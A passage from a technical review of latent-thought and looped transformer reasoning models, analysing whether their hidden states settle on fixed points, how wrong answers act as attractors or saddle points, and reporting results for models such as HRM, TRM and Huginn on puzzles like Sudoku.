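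"Committing" is also an odd description of what CODI's thoughts contain. Shen and colleagues decoded them into words for problems that the model solved. On problems with three intermediate results, the decoded thoughts matched the reference solution 75% of the time. In their worked example, the results 20, 7 and 27 appeared in turn, with seemingly meaningless thoughts in between. A run that passes through successive partial results is calculating, and hasn't settled on one state. The alternation between results and seemingly meaningless thoughts could also explain why CODI's moves so often reverse direction. The decoded thoughts should be treated with the same caution as the search pattern, because the filler-token model matched reference results even more often than CODI did.

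### An experiment that would decide

The experiment would run the model twice on the same problem, adding the nudge to one thought in the second run just before that thought is fed back in. We would measure how much the two runs differ in their later thoughts, stored keys and values, and answer probabilities. Testing random directions isn't enough, because Aswal and colleagues found that a thought's influence is concentrated in a few directions, which a random nudge in 768 dimensions would mostly miss. With GPT-2 small, we could compute the full 768 × 768 Jacobian from the first thought to the sixth, including the paths through the stored keys and values, and find the most expansive direction exactly.

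The chains also have to be longer than six thoughts, but COCONUT's training collapses with 8 or 16, according to Wei and colleagues, and CODI's accuracy peaks at six. Running a six-thought model for 50 thoughts would test it far outside its training. The SIM-CoT versions are the practical starting point because COCONUT with SIM-CoT stays accurate at 8 and 16 thoughts, though a result for them might not carry over to the plain models.

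To find out what causes any difference, we'd train four models from the same GPT-2 weights on the same data, combining each training method (stages or a teacher) with each feedback route (direct or through CODI's extra network). Repeating each with several random seeds would show how much the dynamics vary by chance. If the gaps shrink whenever the extra network is present, the convergence comes from that network rather than from CODI's training method. If they shrink only with the teacher, the training method is responsible.

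To test whether COCONUT explores, we would decode the candidate answers at every thought in the same runs, with the filler-token model as a control. We would conclude that it explores if individual runs moved between rival candidates and replacing one candidate with another changed the final answer.

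## Looped models that settle on a fixed point, and those that do not

Six latent thoughts are too few to show whether a model's state settles. A looped model can apply the same block to the same text hundreds of times, so its state can reach a fixed point in the strict sense, and we can check whether it does.

### Why the text comes back on every loop

Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

z(r+1) = A z(r) + B e + R(z(r), e)

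Here z(r) is a token's vector after r loops, e is the vector that represents that token in the original text, A and B are matrices, and R is everything nonlinear that the layers add.

If we ignore R, each loop multiplies the gap between two runs by A. The runs converge only if A's spectral radius, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If a model receives the text only at the start, each layer adds to the state without shrinking it, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. Whatever R adds in the same direction on every loop then accumulates, as the 1 does in z → z + 1.

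Models that receive the text again often join z and e into one vector and multiply it by a learned matrix. A is the half of this matrix that acts on z, and its entries are random before training. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for large vector length D, A's spectral radius is below 1 if the standard deviation of these random entries is below 1/√D. Xavier initialisation, a common choice, gives a standard deviation of about 0.82/√D here, so the radius starts at about 0.82. After training, it was 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary Llama model converted to looping, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two similar conversions. Huginn's was 0.24, but this figure is less informative because Huginn rescales its state after every layer and the equation omits that step.

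A small spectral radius doesn't guarantee that the whole loop contracts, because R can expand. The linear part of z → 0.5z + tanh(2z) halves the distance between any two states, but the full map has slope 2.5 at 0, so states near 0 move apart.

Re-supplying the text on every loop also gives each text its own fixed points. Without this, the text can only select which basin the run starts in. Labovich proves that this selection is hard to learn because the effect of a small early change fades exponentially near an attractor, which is also why latching is hard to learn in a recurrent network. When the text is present on every loop, the effect of a small change in it instead approaches (I − J)⁻¹K, where J and K are the Jacobians with respect to the state and the text. For the halving map with input, z → 0.5z + u, J is 0.5 and K is 1, so the formula gives 2, which matches the fixed point at 2u.

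Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums (running totals of a string of bits). After training on 32-bit prefix sums, the models that did not receive the input again at each loop solved none of the 512-bit problems. In all three tasks, the best models that received the input again beat the best that did not on the harder test problems. Rescaling the state after each update improved results by a further 13 points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

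*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) compared two ways of feeding input to the loop in a language model with 60 million parameters. The loop receives the output of an ordinary transformer instead of the raw text. When the loop received this output only at the start, 12.4% of tokens settled within the allowed number of loops. When the output was added back on every loop, 99.7% settled, and perplexity improved from 51.9 to 34.1.

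### Four looped language models

Blayney and colleagues ran four trained models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K questions with their solutions. They measured how far each layer's state was from its value at the last loop.

| Model | Layers in the block | Loops in training | Text on every loop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | settles |
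| Parcae | 6 | 8 | yes | settles |
| Ouro | 24 | 4 | no | drifts |

The distance reaches zero at loop 128 in any model, because that loop is the reference. If the state moved toward that point at constant speed, the distance would shrink at a constant rate, but in the three settling models it fell steeply in the first few loops. Settling like this is also good evidence that nearby states converge. Labovich points out that rounding errors keep nudging the state, so a model will rarely stay at a fixed point that doesn't attract.

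In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did not settle on a fixed point, but circled, drifted or did something harder to classify. With a long system prompt that gave the model a persona, this share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such tokens were rare at every threshold they tried.

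Ouro also differs from the other models in its normalisation, training and block size, so the missing text may not be the only cause of its drift. Blayney and colleagues therefore tested untrained 12-layer models with each normalisation scheme, with and without re-supplied text. No scheme was stable without the text. One appeared to converge when measured by cosine similarity, but only because the norm of its state kept growing. With the text, most schemes settled but Ouro's did not, so re-supplying the text might not be enough to make Ouro settle.

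A model that drifts can still work well for the number of loops it was trained on, and its difference from a model that settles appears when they run for longer. Blayney and colleagues recount the developers' reports that Ouro gets worse beyond its trained number of loops, while Huginn stays as good or improves.

Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of stability in a Parcae model with 140 million parameters. They replaced A with a single number, ρ, and trained a separate model at each of several values of ρ from 0.25 to 1.0, with an average of 8 loops and a maximum of 16. With ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing beyond the trained range of loops and predictions got worse. With ρ = 0.25, perplexity stayed level, and each layer's attention kept the same pattern up to loop 128.

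Extra loops do no harm once a looped model has settled, but they don't necessarily help. In Huginn, a simple classifier that answers multiple-choice science questions from the model's state improved for about ten loops and then levelled off.

### What settling is meant to provide

A looped model is path-independent if, for a given text, it reaches the same final state from every starting state. Different texts can still lead to different final states. A path-independent model recovers from any disturbance partway through, because the disturbed state is another starting state. According to Labovich, Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that path independence improves reasoning on a wide range of problems.

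The second benefit is a stopping rule. A model can stop when the residual ‖F(z; x) − z‖, the distance the next loop would move the state, becomes small. If every loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, with λ < 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the residual divided by 1 − λ. A small residual alone therefore doesn't show that a slowly converging model has nearly finished. A residual of 0.01 puts the state within 0.02 of the fixed point if λ = 0.5, but only within 1 if λ = 0.99.

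The third is that a model can use more loops on problems harder than those it saw in training. This works only if the state is still improving after the trained number of loops and the attractor it eventually reaches encodes the right answer.

### Three designs that aim for a fixed point

Equilibrium Reasoners comes closest to testing all three claims. Huang and colleagues started from an ordinary network with 42 different layers, which solved 2.6% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles where every cell must be right. When they repeated two layers 21 times instead, the score rose to 32.6%, although both networks solved about 94% of their training puzzles. Running sixteen times as many layers, with a loss and a weight update after each stage, raised it to 74.7%. The score reached 84.8% when they also updated one part of the state more often than another and let training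 stop early on puzzles that were easy for the model.

They then added random starting states and a little noise at each update during training to make the right attractors easier to reach. The random starts also push the model towards path independence, since it has to give the same answer to a puzzle from different starting states.

| Model and test budget | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
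| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 55.0% | 0.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 16 outer loops | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 64 outer loops | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, 64 outer loops from each of 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

HRM and TRM are earlier small looped models for puzzles. The last row uses 512 times as much computation as the 16-loop row, so the third row is the fair comparison with TRM. In that row, the new training adds 1.6 points on Sudoku and 37 on mazes.

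The benefit of more loops is clearer. On a test set called Sudoku-Lite, accuracy from a single start was 84.3% after 16 outer loops, 90.9% after 64, 94.6% after 256 and 96.1% after 1,024, though training never used more than 16. In the 1,024-loop setting, a learned stopping signal cut the average to 59 loops and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

The gain from 128 starts shows that the model isn't fully path-independent, since extra starts would change nothing if they all led to the same state. Huang and colleagues chose the run whose state was changing least at the end. This worked after their training changes, but for plain TRM it could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs settled on wrong answers.

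*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that stops looping when its state converges. Between loops, the model multiplies the state by learned numbers α and adds the input again. If the block multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, and all the α values are equal, then one loop multiplies that distance by at most αL, so the model contracts globally when αL is below 1. Training can change both α and L, so this condition is not guaranteed, and on some inputs the state oscillates around the fixed point instead of reaching it.

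To remove the oscillation, they move the state only part of the way to its next value, with

z(r+1) = ηF(z(r); x) + (1 − η)z(r)

where η is between 0 and 1. This leaves the fixed points where they are. Suppose F multiplies a displacement by −1.1, so the state jumps from side to side and slowly moves away. With η = 0.5 the factor becomes −0.05, and the oscillation dies out almost at once. If F multiplies the displacement by +1.1, the factor becomes 1.05, and no η between 0 and 1 brings it below 1. Damping can therefore stop an oscillation but can't turn a saddle point's escaping direction into an attracting one. The model reduces η only after the residual has stopped improving for several loops.

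Movahedi and colleagues tested the stopping rule on working out the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five items. Their model, trained on sequences of 32, got 98.1% right on sequences of 128 and used more loops for longer sequences. TRM with an added convolution, which suits this task, scored 91.4% with a fixed number of loops and 65.3% when its learned stopping signal set the number.

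In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer first produces an output vector, and a smaller looped block refines it. Their solver, Anderson acceleration, combines several past states to jump towards the fixed point. Such a solver can also find fixed points that repel, so a state it finds isn't necessarily an attractor of the plain loop. For example, z → 2z − 1 has a fixed point at 1, but repeated updates from 3 move away from it, to 5, 9, 17 and so on. The updates from 3 and 5 move z by 2 and 4, and a straight line through these two measurements reaches zero at z = 1, so the solver finds the fixed point in one jump.

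Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training favours convergent dynamics because the exact gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which becomes ill-conditioned as the map approaches instability. But they train their language models with an approximation that omits this factor, so the argument doesn't directly apply to those models. Their evidence for convergence is that 99.7% of tokens settled, and that the state in one plot stops moving after about eight updates.

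The table gives perplexity on held-out text. Parcae is the stable looped model from Blayney and colleagues' comparison.

| Parameters | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

The improvement over Parcae is 3 to 4%. The largest Attractor Model also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text, both on the paper's main benchmark and on a test of long-range word prediction. It did slightly worse on held-out text, at 12.09 against the transformer's 11.95.

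After training, these models gained little from looping. Quality peaked after a single refinement step, and the transformer's first proposal was already nearly as good. The proposal had moved closer to the fixed point during training, a change Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call equilibrium internalization. So the loop may have improved the model by giving the transformer a better training target, rather than by letting it reason for longer about each question.

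The puzzle scores of all these models are less certain than they look in the tables. Movahedi and colleagues retrained two of the models, and Park and Rusch (*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, 2026) tested several released models and retrained one.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme, as first reported | Released weights, tested by others | Retrained by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 74.7% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
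| Attractor Model, 27 million parameters | 91.4% | not tested | 71.4% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, one start | 93.0% | 89.9% | not tested |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | 94.2% | 91.5% | 83.7% |

The retrained Attractor Model did no better than TRM. Huang and colleagues reported a higher figure for TRM, 84.8%, probably because they used a version that passes information between cells through an MLP instead of attention.

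### Equal accuracy, different ways of losing stability

Two looped models can solve the same task perfectly and still have different dynamics. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained 15 tiny looped transformers, each with a state of 16 numbers. Each model had to report whether a signal was positive or negative, sometimes after the signal had disappeared, so it had to hold its decision. The models differed in how often the signal disappeared and in their random initial weights. All 15 reached an accuracy of 1.000 on new examples.

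Kim then increased the evidence for one decision while tracking the fixed point that holds the other. In some networks, that fixed point met a saddle point and both vanished, which is called a fold. The neuron z → tanh(2z + u) that stored one bit behaves the same way. Its attractor near −0.96 vanishes when the input u passes 0.53, and the state then moves to the positive side.

Just past a fold, the fixed point is gone, but the map still moves states only slightly near its old position, so a run slows down there. If ε is how far the evidence is past the fold, the number of steps needed to pass this region scales as 1/√ε, so a problem 100 times closer to the fold takes about ten times as long. An input of 0.6 switched the neuron in 12 steps, and an input of 0.54 takes about 40.

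This gives a rule for the number of loops a whole set of problems needs. If a problem at distance ε takes A/√ε loops, where A is now a constant of the network, it remains unsolved after N loops when ε < A²/N². If the problems are spread evenly in ε near the fold, the unsolved share falls as N⁻², so doubling the number of loops cuts it to a quarter. A problem still unsolved after N loops will need about 2N in total, on average. Kim computed the constants from derivatives of each trained network, without fitting them to the solving times. Across 84,000 problems in seven networks with folds, the predicted unsolved share at one chosen number of loops was 1%, and the measured shares were 0.70 to 1.10%.

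In other networks, the fixed point remained but became unstable. A pair of complex eigenvalues of its Jacobian passed 1 in magnitude, so states spiralled away from it and then circled nearby. In the network that Kim examined closely, one turn took about 42 loops. The circling began when h passed 0.0386, but the state didn't escape until h was about 29% higher, and the N⁻² rule didn't apply. In a third group, the fixed point stayed stable over the whole range tested.

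The type of dynamics depended more on the random initial weights than on the task. Of ten networks trained on the same task from different initial weights, five had folds, one had a rotating instability, one stayed stable throughout and three had only one attractor. Eight of the ten had their final type by training step 250. The spectral radius of A was 0.90 in all these networks and didn't predict the type, since the instabilities came from the nonlinear part.

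These networks make one yes-or-no decision from one token, so it is not yet known whether large looped models solve problems on the same N⁻² schedule. Kim suggests checking how many loops each problem takes in existing models.

### Slow oscillations

Oscillations can also delay a model that does eventually settle. Near a fixed point, Park and Rusch split the distance still to go into an oscillating part u and the rest, e. For example:

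u → −0.95u and e → 0.5e + u

On its own, e would halve at every loop and fall from 1 to below 0.01 in seven loops. But u keeps pushing e, and at every loop u changes sign and shrinks by only 5%. If both start at 1, e takes 83 loops to fall below 0.01 and stay there.

Park and Rusch found such slow modes in Fixed-Point Reasoners, where the state alternates between two sides of the fixed point, and in HRM, where it spirals inwards. To test their effect, they took a run that was close to a correct fixed point, removed only the oscillating part of the remaining distance, and let the original model continue. The rest of the state then settled sooner, by about the number of loops the linear calculation predicted, and the decoded answer didn't change.

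Suppressing the alternation throughout a run, starting before the answer had stabilised, lowered accuracy. The alternation may therefore contribute to the computation, although repeatedly altering the state could also lower accuracy for other reasons. This result is compatible with the damping in Fixed-Point Reasoners, which starts only when the residual has stopped improving and helped most when also used in training.

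Park and Rusch's own model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, allows its state to rotate. It treats each token's vector as a list of complex numbers and guarantees that multiplying the whole list by a common phase e^(iφ) leaves the answer unchanged. The stopping test ignores such rotations, so the model can stop once everything that affects the answer has settled, even if its state is still rotating. It solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme and stopped after a median of 27 loops, compared with 122 for the Fixed-Point Reasoner. Each loop takes about one and a half times as long, but the median puzzle took 1.9 seconds instead of 5.4.

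### Reading an answer from a state that keeps moving

If a looped model's state cycles forever, its answer can depend on when the model stops. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) shows an Equilibrium Reasoner whose state cycles on a maze problem while its answer alternates between right and wrong. Their model averages the output layer's scores for each possible value of each cell over the run, instead of using only the last iteration's scores, and then picks the value with the highest average.

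If the state settles, the average of the scores over the loops approaches the scores at the fixed point, and if it alternates between two points, the average approaches the mean of the scores at those points. In general, the average weights each region of states by the share of loops the run spends there. Mathematicians call the long-run distribution of states an invariant measure, because one more update leaves it unchanged even though the individual states move.

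Inui and colleagues counted a run as unsettled if the relative change in its state did not stay below 0.05 throughout the last 64 loops. They then checked whether the answers in the unsettled runs stayed the same over those loops. The table gives the results on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Model | Unsettled runs | Of these: constant and right | Constant and wrong | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Equilibrium Reasoner | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
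| Same, with averaging and a retrained output layer | 4.1% | 3.4% | 79.7% | 16.9% |
| Smaller state, trained on the final answer | 4.5% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| Smaller state, trained on the average | 50.3% | 97.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Averaging the outputs of an existing model made its answers stable, but most of the stable answers were wrong. Training with the average from the start had a much larger effect. About half the runs never settled, and nearly all of those gave a constant, correct answer. The share that never settled varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Results on mazes were similar, with 51% of runs never settling and 97.5% of those giving a constant, correct answer. A looped model can therefore reason accurately on these puzzles without reaching a fixed point, if its training rewards an answer that doesn't depend on one.

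### What a fixed point says about the reasoning

At a fixed point, another loop won't change the answer, and if the point attracts, small errors in the state will fade. The answer can still be wrong. In Park and Rusch's tests, the Fixed-Point Reasoner stopped on every Sudoku-Extreme puzzle, and 8.9% of its answers were wrong. The Quotient Recurrent Reasoner stopped on 98% of the puzzles and was wrong on 0.1% of those. In Inui and colleagues' tests, every settled run of the released Equilibrium Reasoner gave the right answer on Sudoku, but 1.5% of its settled runs on mazes were wrong. The reliability of a settled answer therefore depends on the model and the task, and we have to measure it.

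A block whose only fixed points were valid solutions would act as a checker. Training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards correct outputs only on the training puzzles and from the states the model visits while working on them. The block can still have fixed points that encode mistakes, either at other states or on other puzzles.

We can also learn little from the fixed point about the steps that led to it. A path-independent model would reach the same final state whether it had eliminated possibilities one by one or recognised a familiar pattern in two loops. To tell which it had done, we would have to examine its states from before it settled.

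## Wrong answers as attractors and as saddle points

A wrong answer reached by a looped model is an attractor if all small displacements around it shrink, and extra loops then can't help. If displacements grow along even one direction, the answer is a saddle point, and the state will almost always leave it.

The state can take a long time to leave a wrong answer. Suppose it is 0.01 away along one direction, and each loop multiplies that distance by μ.

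| μ | Loops until the distance reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | never |
| 1.01 | 463 |
| 1.1 | 49 |
| 2 | 7 |

After 16 loops, the distance is 0.0085 if μ = 0.99 and 0.0117 if μ = 1.01. A model that stops there would look stuck in both cases, but only the trap with μ = 0.99 is permanent.

### False fixed points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle solver that scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme, computes a training loss after every loop but traces each loss back through only one loop. The justification for this shortcut assumes that a correct answer is a fixed point, meaning that further loops don't change it. Ren and Liu (2026) tested that assumption in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*

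On the very hard puzzles of the test set, HRM kept a solution once it had found it. But when Ren and Liu blanked out one row or just one cell of completed grids, HRM kept the right answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. It often filled the blanks correctly in the first loops and then overwrote them, and it sometimes never solved a grid with a single blank cell. HRM can fail this way because its output layer rewrites all 81 cells, including those the puzzle gives.

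Ren and Liu attribute this to training only on very hard puzzles, which gives HRM little practice with nearly finished grids. When they added a partly filled-in copy of each training puzzle, the failures disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9%. So the right answer to a puzzle isn't necessarily an attractor, even in a model that solves much harder puzzles.

Wrong answers can also hold the state. Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from loop to loop, but on a single puzzle it typically drops a little, stays level for many loops, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The smooth average comes from sudden drops at different times. Ren and Liu sorted the runs into four types:

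- The state finds the solution within the first few loops.
- The state lingers near one point for many loops, then jumps to the solution.
- The state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- The state converges to a fixed point that encodes a wrong answer.

For a puzzle of the second type, they started HRM from many states on a plane containing the false point and the true one. States that started nearer the true point reached the solution in one or two loops. Those that started nearer the false point stayed near it for a long and variable number of loops, or forever.

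Ren and Liu call both points attractors. But HRM's update is deterministic and the puzzle doesn't change during a run, so a state that eventually leaves the false point was never in its basin. For the runs that leave, the false point behaves like a saddle point or a region where the state moves very slowly. It may still be an attractor for the runs that stay. A two-dimensional plot could easily miss a direction of escape, because the state has many more dimensions.

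Ren and Liu also tried to explain why the state stays at false points. They counted the repeated digits in every row, column and box of a filled grid. A solved grid scores 0. Swapping two digits in the same row but different boxes of a solved grid gives 4, because two columns and two boxes now contain a repeat. In their example, the count rose slightly on the way from the false point to the true one before it fell to 0, so the false point was a shallow local minimum. They caution that this doesn't show that HRM minimises such a count.

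They conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning, since most loops make no visible progress and the answer arrives suddenly. Escape from a saddle point would look the same. If displacement grows by a factor of μ = 1.1 per loop, a displacement of 0.01 takes 25 loops to reach 0.1 and another 24 to reach 1. The decoded answer could stay the same for most of that time while the state moved away from the saddle point, so a flat error curve doesn't show that the loops are doing nothing. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* describes iterative refinement in HRM's hidden state.

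The better evidence for Ren and Liu's view is how much HRM gains from several attempts. They made nine relabelled versions of each puzzle, for example by swapping the 3s and 7s, which doesn't change its logic. They also ran ten versions of the model saved about 1,000 updates apart late in training. In each case they took a majority vote among the runs that HRM's own stopping signal had ended.

| Training puzzles | One run | Ten saved models | Relabelled puzzles | Both |
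|---|---|---|---|---|
| very hard ones only | 55.0% | 64.2% | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| with partly filled-in copies | 59.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 96.9% |

Relabelling can't make a puzzle easier, so the gains from it suggest that whether HRM solves a puzzle depends partly on an arbitrary choice of symbols. This is consistent with HRM's state settling into the first basin it reaches. But voting over several imperfect models usually helps whatever their dynamics, so the gains alone don't establish that false attractors caused the failures.

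### Do failed runs stay or leave?

*Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which simplifies HRM to a single two-layer network. TRM carries an answer state, which it decodes into the grid, and a reasoning state, which it never decodes. In one loop it updates the reasoning state 18 times and the answer state three times. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes failed TRM runs as levelling off at stable attractors with high error, and reports that adding noise to the initial answer state and making more attempts lets the model escape them.

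The simplest test of whether a run is stuck is to let it continue. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna and colleagues ran two TRMs on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 loops instead of the usual 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the TRM with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the one without. More than two thirds of the apparent failures at 16 loops were therefore unfinished runs.

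That share depends on the task. Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, gave a TRM up to 16 further passes of 16 loops on each puzzle it had failed. This recovered 73.8% of the failures on Sudoku-Extreme, but only 15.6% on a mixture of five other sets of pencil puzzles, one of them also Sudoku. So no more than about a quarter of the Sudoku-Extreme failures (26.2%) can be permanent traps, while on the mixture the upper limit is 84.4%.

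Even the runs that never finish are mostly not at a fixed point. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a TRM an average budget of 6,400 loops per Sudoku puzzle and examined the 4,320 puzzles it still got wrong. The state had almost stopped moving in 239 of them and was still moving irregularly in 4,073.

They estimated the Jacobian's spectral radius, which is below 1 at an attracting fixed point, for the 239 nearly stationary states. The median estimate was 0.919 and all were below 1, but only 128 of the calculations converged. They then perturbed each state in 16 random directions, at seven sizes up to the state's own norm, and ran 64 more loops. Every run ended with its original wrong answer without passing through a correct one. This is good evidence that some wrong answers are attractors with large basins,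 at least in random directions.

After the largest nudges, only 6.8% of runs returned to the original state within those 64 loops. The others may have been converging slowly, or may have reached a different state that decodes to the same grid.

The irregular runs don't fit neatly into either case. At the largest nudge, only 0.13% of them gave a valid answer, and almost all stayed within the region they had occupied before. They could be on a chaotic attractor whose states all decode to wrong grids, or on a very long transient that would eventually reach the solution. Several puzzles remained unsolved after 2.9 million loops, but no finite run can rule out a later escape. The runs whose error levels off may include many irregular runs, because the decoded error can stay steady while the hidden state keeps moving.

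### Ways out of a wrong answer

If a wrong answer is a permanent trap, the model needs a new starting state, a push large enough to cross the basin boundary, or a different map. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds random noise to TRM's reasoning state before every loop and runs many copies. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the right answer and 92 stayed in the same wrong region. At that rate, 25 runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one success. To recognise a success, the model uses its halting score, a second output trained to predict whether the current answer is correct.

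Illouz tested which of TRM's two states keeps a failed run stuck. After every 16 loops, he replaced one state with random vectors in the cells that the puzzle leaves blank, then let the run continue. On Sudoku-Extreme, replacing the answer state solved 56.8% of the failures that remained after continuing unchanged, while replacing the reasoning state solved 1.8%. On the other puzzles, the figures were 22.2% and 4.1%, respectively.

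The difference probably comes from how the two states interact. TRM recomputes the reasoning state many times from the puzzle and the current answer, so disturbances to it fade quickly. One loop after Illouz randomised the reasoning state, its cosine similarity to an undisturbed copy had recovered to 0.829. When the answer state was randomised instead, the reasoning state's similarity to its copy was only 0.565. So the reasoning state largely depends on the answer, and a wrong answer keeps producing reasoning that supports it.

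Shi and colleagues instead change the map by writing a tentative digit into a blank cell of the puzzle and restarting the model, which then treats that digit as part of the question. In one example, the state was almost stationary at a wrong answer, moving by 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of its length per loop. With the extra digit, the same state moved by 22.5% of its length in one loop, and the run reached the correct answer. They also proved, with computer assistance, that in small models for 4 × 4 Sudoku, continuously varying the input can make a wrong attractor meet an unstable fixed point so that both vanish, which is the fold that Kim found in tiny looped transformers.

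The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme for one ordinary run and for each method. The methods all use the halting score to choose an answer, without checking it against the Sudoku rules.

| Method | What varies | One run | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sghaier and colleagues | noise on the reasoning state | 87.28% | 98.75% |
| Illouz, up to 64 restarts | random answer state at the start | 85.9% | 99.4% |
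| Shi and colleagues | tentative digits, relabelled or rearranged puzzles | 86.0% | 99.7% |

The test sets and trained models differ, so small differences between rows mean little. All three methods show that TRM's weights can solve nearly all the puzzles that a single run fails.

### Fractal settling times

When a run passes close to a saddle point, a small change in its starting state can greatly change how long it is delayed. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues measured this sensitivity by varying the starting state while keeping the problem fixed.

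They picked a base state z₀ and two random perpendicular directions u and v in the state space, which for Sudoku has about 50,000 dimensions. They started the model from z₀ + au + bv for a 200 × 200 grid of values of a and b, and made a map by colouring each start by the number of loops before the decoded answer stopped changing. On easy problems the maps were smooth. On hard ones they had intricate boundaries between fast and slow starts, with finer detail appearing at higher magnification.

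Lai and colleagues call the regions of these maps "basins", although nearly all the starting points on a given map lead to the same answer. In the sense used so far, those points lie in one basin and differ only in how long they take to reach the answer.

Saddle points can produce such a pattern. A run at distance d from the surface that leads into a saddle point is delayed by roughly ln(1/d) ÷ ln μ loops, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. Runs that start on opposite sides of the surface leave the saddle point in opposite directions, and each may then pass another saddle point with its own surface. Traced back to the starting plane, the surfaces of several saddle points can form a very finely folded pattern.

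To measure complexity, they divided each map into small boxes and computed the Shannon entropy of the settling times in each box. If every start in a box settles at loop 10, the entropy is 0. If half settle at loop 10 and half at loop 20, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average over the boxes, called the basin entropy, rose strongly with the mean number of loops. Part of that relationship is probably built in, because a map where every start settles within two or three loops has few distinct values and can't have a high entropy.

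They also estimated how the share of uncertain starts scales with ε, where a start is uncertain if a shift of size ε changes its settling time. If the boundary is a smooth line, halving ε halves that share. If the share scales as ε to the power 0.1, halving ε reduces it by only 7%, and we would need to shrink ε about a thousandfold to halve it.

For the population statistics, Lai and colleagues compared points one to five pixels apart, which is a narrow range for showing that a pattern repeats at every scale, though their separate magnifications cover a wider one. Some models produced true fractals, while others produced "slim" fractals, which become simpler under magnification until the boundary is an ordinary surface. In the models with slim fractals, knowing the starting state precisely enough would make the settling time predictable.

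The tasks were Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and the arithmetic game Countdown. The models included TRM, a Fixed-Point Reasoner, an Equilibrium Reasoner and a fine-tuned Parcae. Each combination of model and task contributed at least 300 maps.

Lai and colleagues excluded any map on which fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final answer or more than 1% were still changing at the loop limit. This removed most cases of rival attractors and most runs that never settle, so the statistics describe delays before convergence, not permanent traps.

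### What happens near the saddle points

Lai and colleagues compared two runs that started close together on the same puzzle. One went straight to the solution, while the other took a long detour and lingered in one region on the way. The states in such regions decode to nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze paths that enter a dead end.

To locate the detours on a whole map, they used a version of the fast Lyapunov indicator, which astronomers developed to study the stability of asteroid orbits. At each loop, it compares the answer decoded from one start with those decoded from its neighbours on the grid, then records the largest difference during the run. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent would not reveal these detours if the runs later converged. For the runs of tanh(2z) from 0.01 and 0.02, the long-run exponent is negative, but the indicator records their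 largest gap, 0.25.

Across puzzles, the indicator was higher when the decoded answer changed more often per loop before settling. Lai and colleagues interpret this as runs passing through several candidate solutions. Some correlation is expected anyway, because they computed both quantities from decoded answers, and a run that changes its answer often has more chances to differ from its neighbours.

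The evidence for saddle points in the large models is therefore indirect. A saddle point would produce a slow, nearly correct state followed by an escape, but a region of merely slow motion could look similar. Searching for fixed points near the slow states and counting the eigenvalues above 1 at each one would settle the question.

Krishna and colleagues measured the Jacobian at the states that TRM visits. At loop 512, solved puzzles had a median gain of 0.25 to 0.31 along the direction in which the state was moving, so each move was much shorter than the last. The largest gain in any direction was about 27. When they nudged a solved state of the attention-based TRM along that direction, the nudge grew about 28-fold in one loop but had shrunk to a ninth of its original size after 16 loops. In the version without attention, it was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 loops.

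These models therefore expand some differences at every state Krishna and colleagues tested, including states where the puzzle is solved, yet they converge. For the unsolved puzzles, the state was still moving at loop 512, and the gain along its direction of motion was 2.09.

### Wrong answers that lose their stability in training

Lai and colleagues also trained a small looped transformer from scratch and tracked how its wrong answers changed. The task was to solve eight equations in eight unknowns modulo 3. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate solutions.

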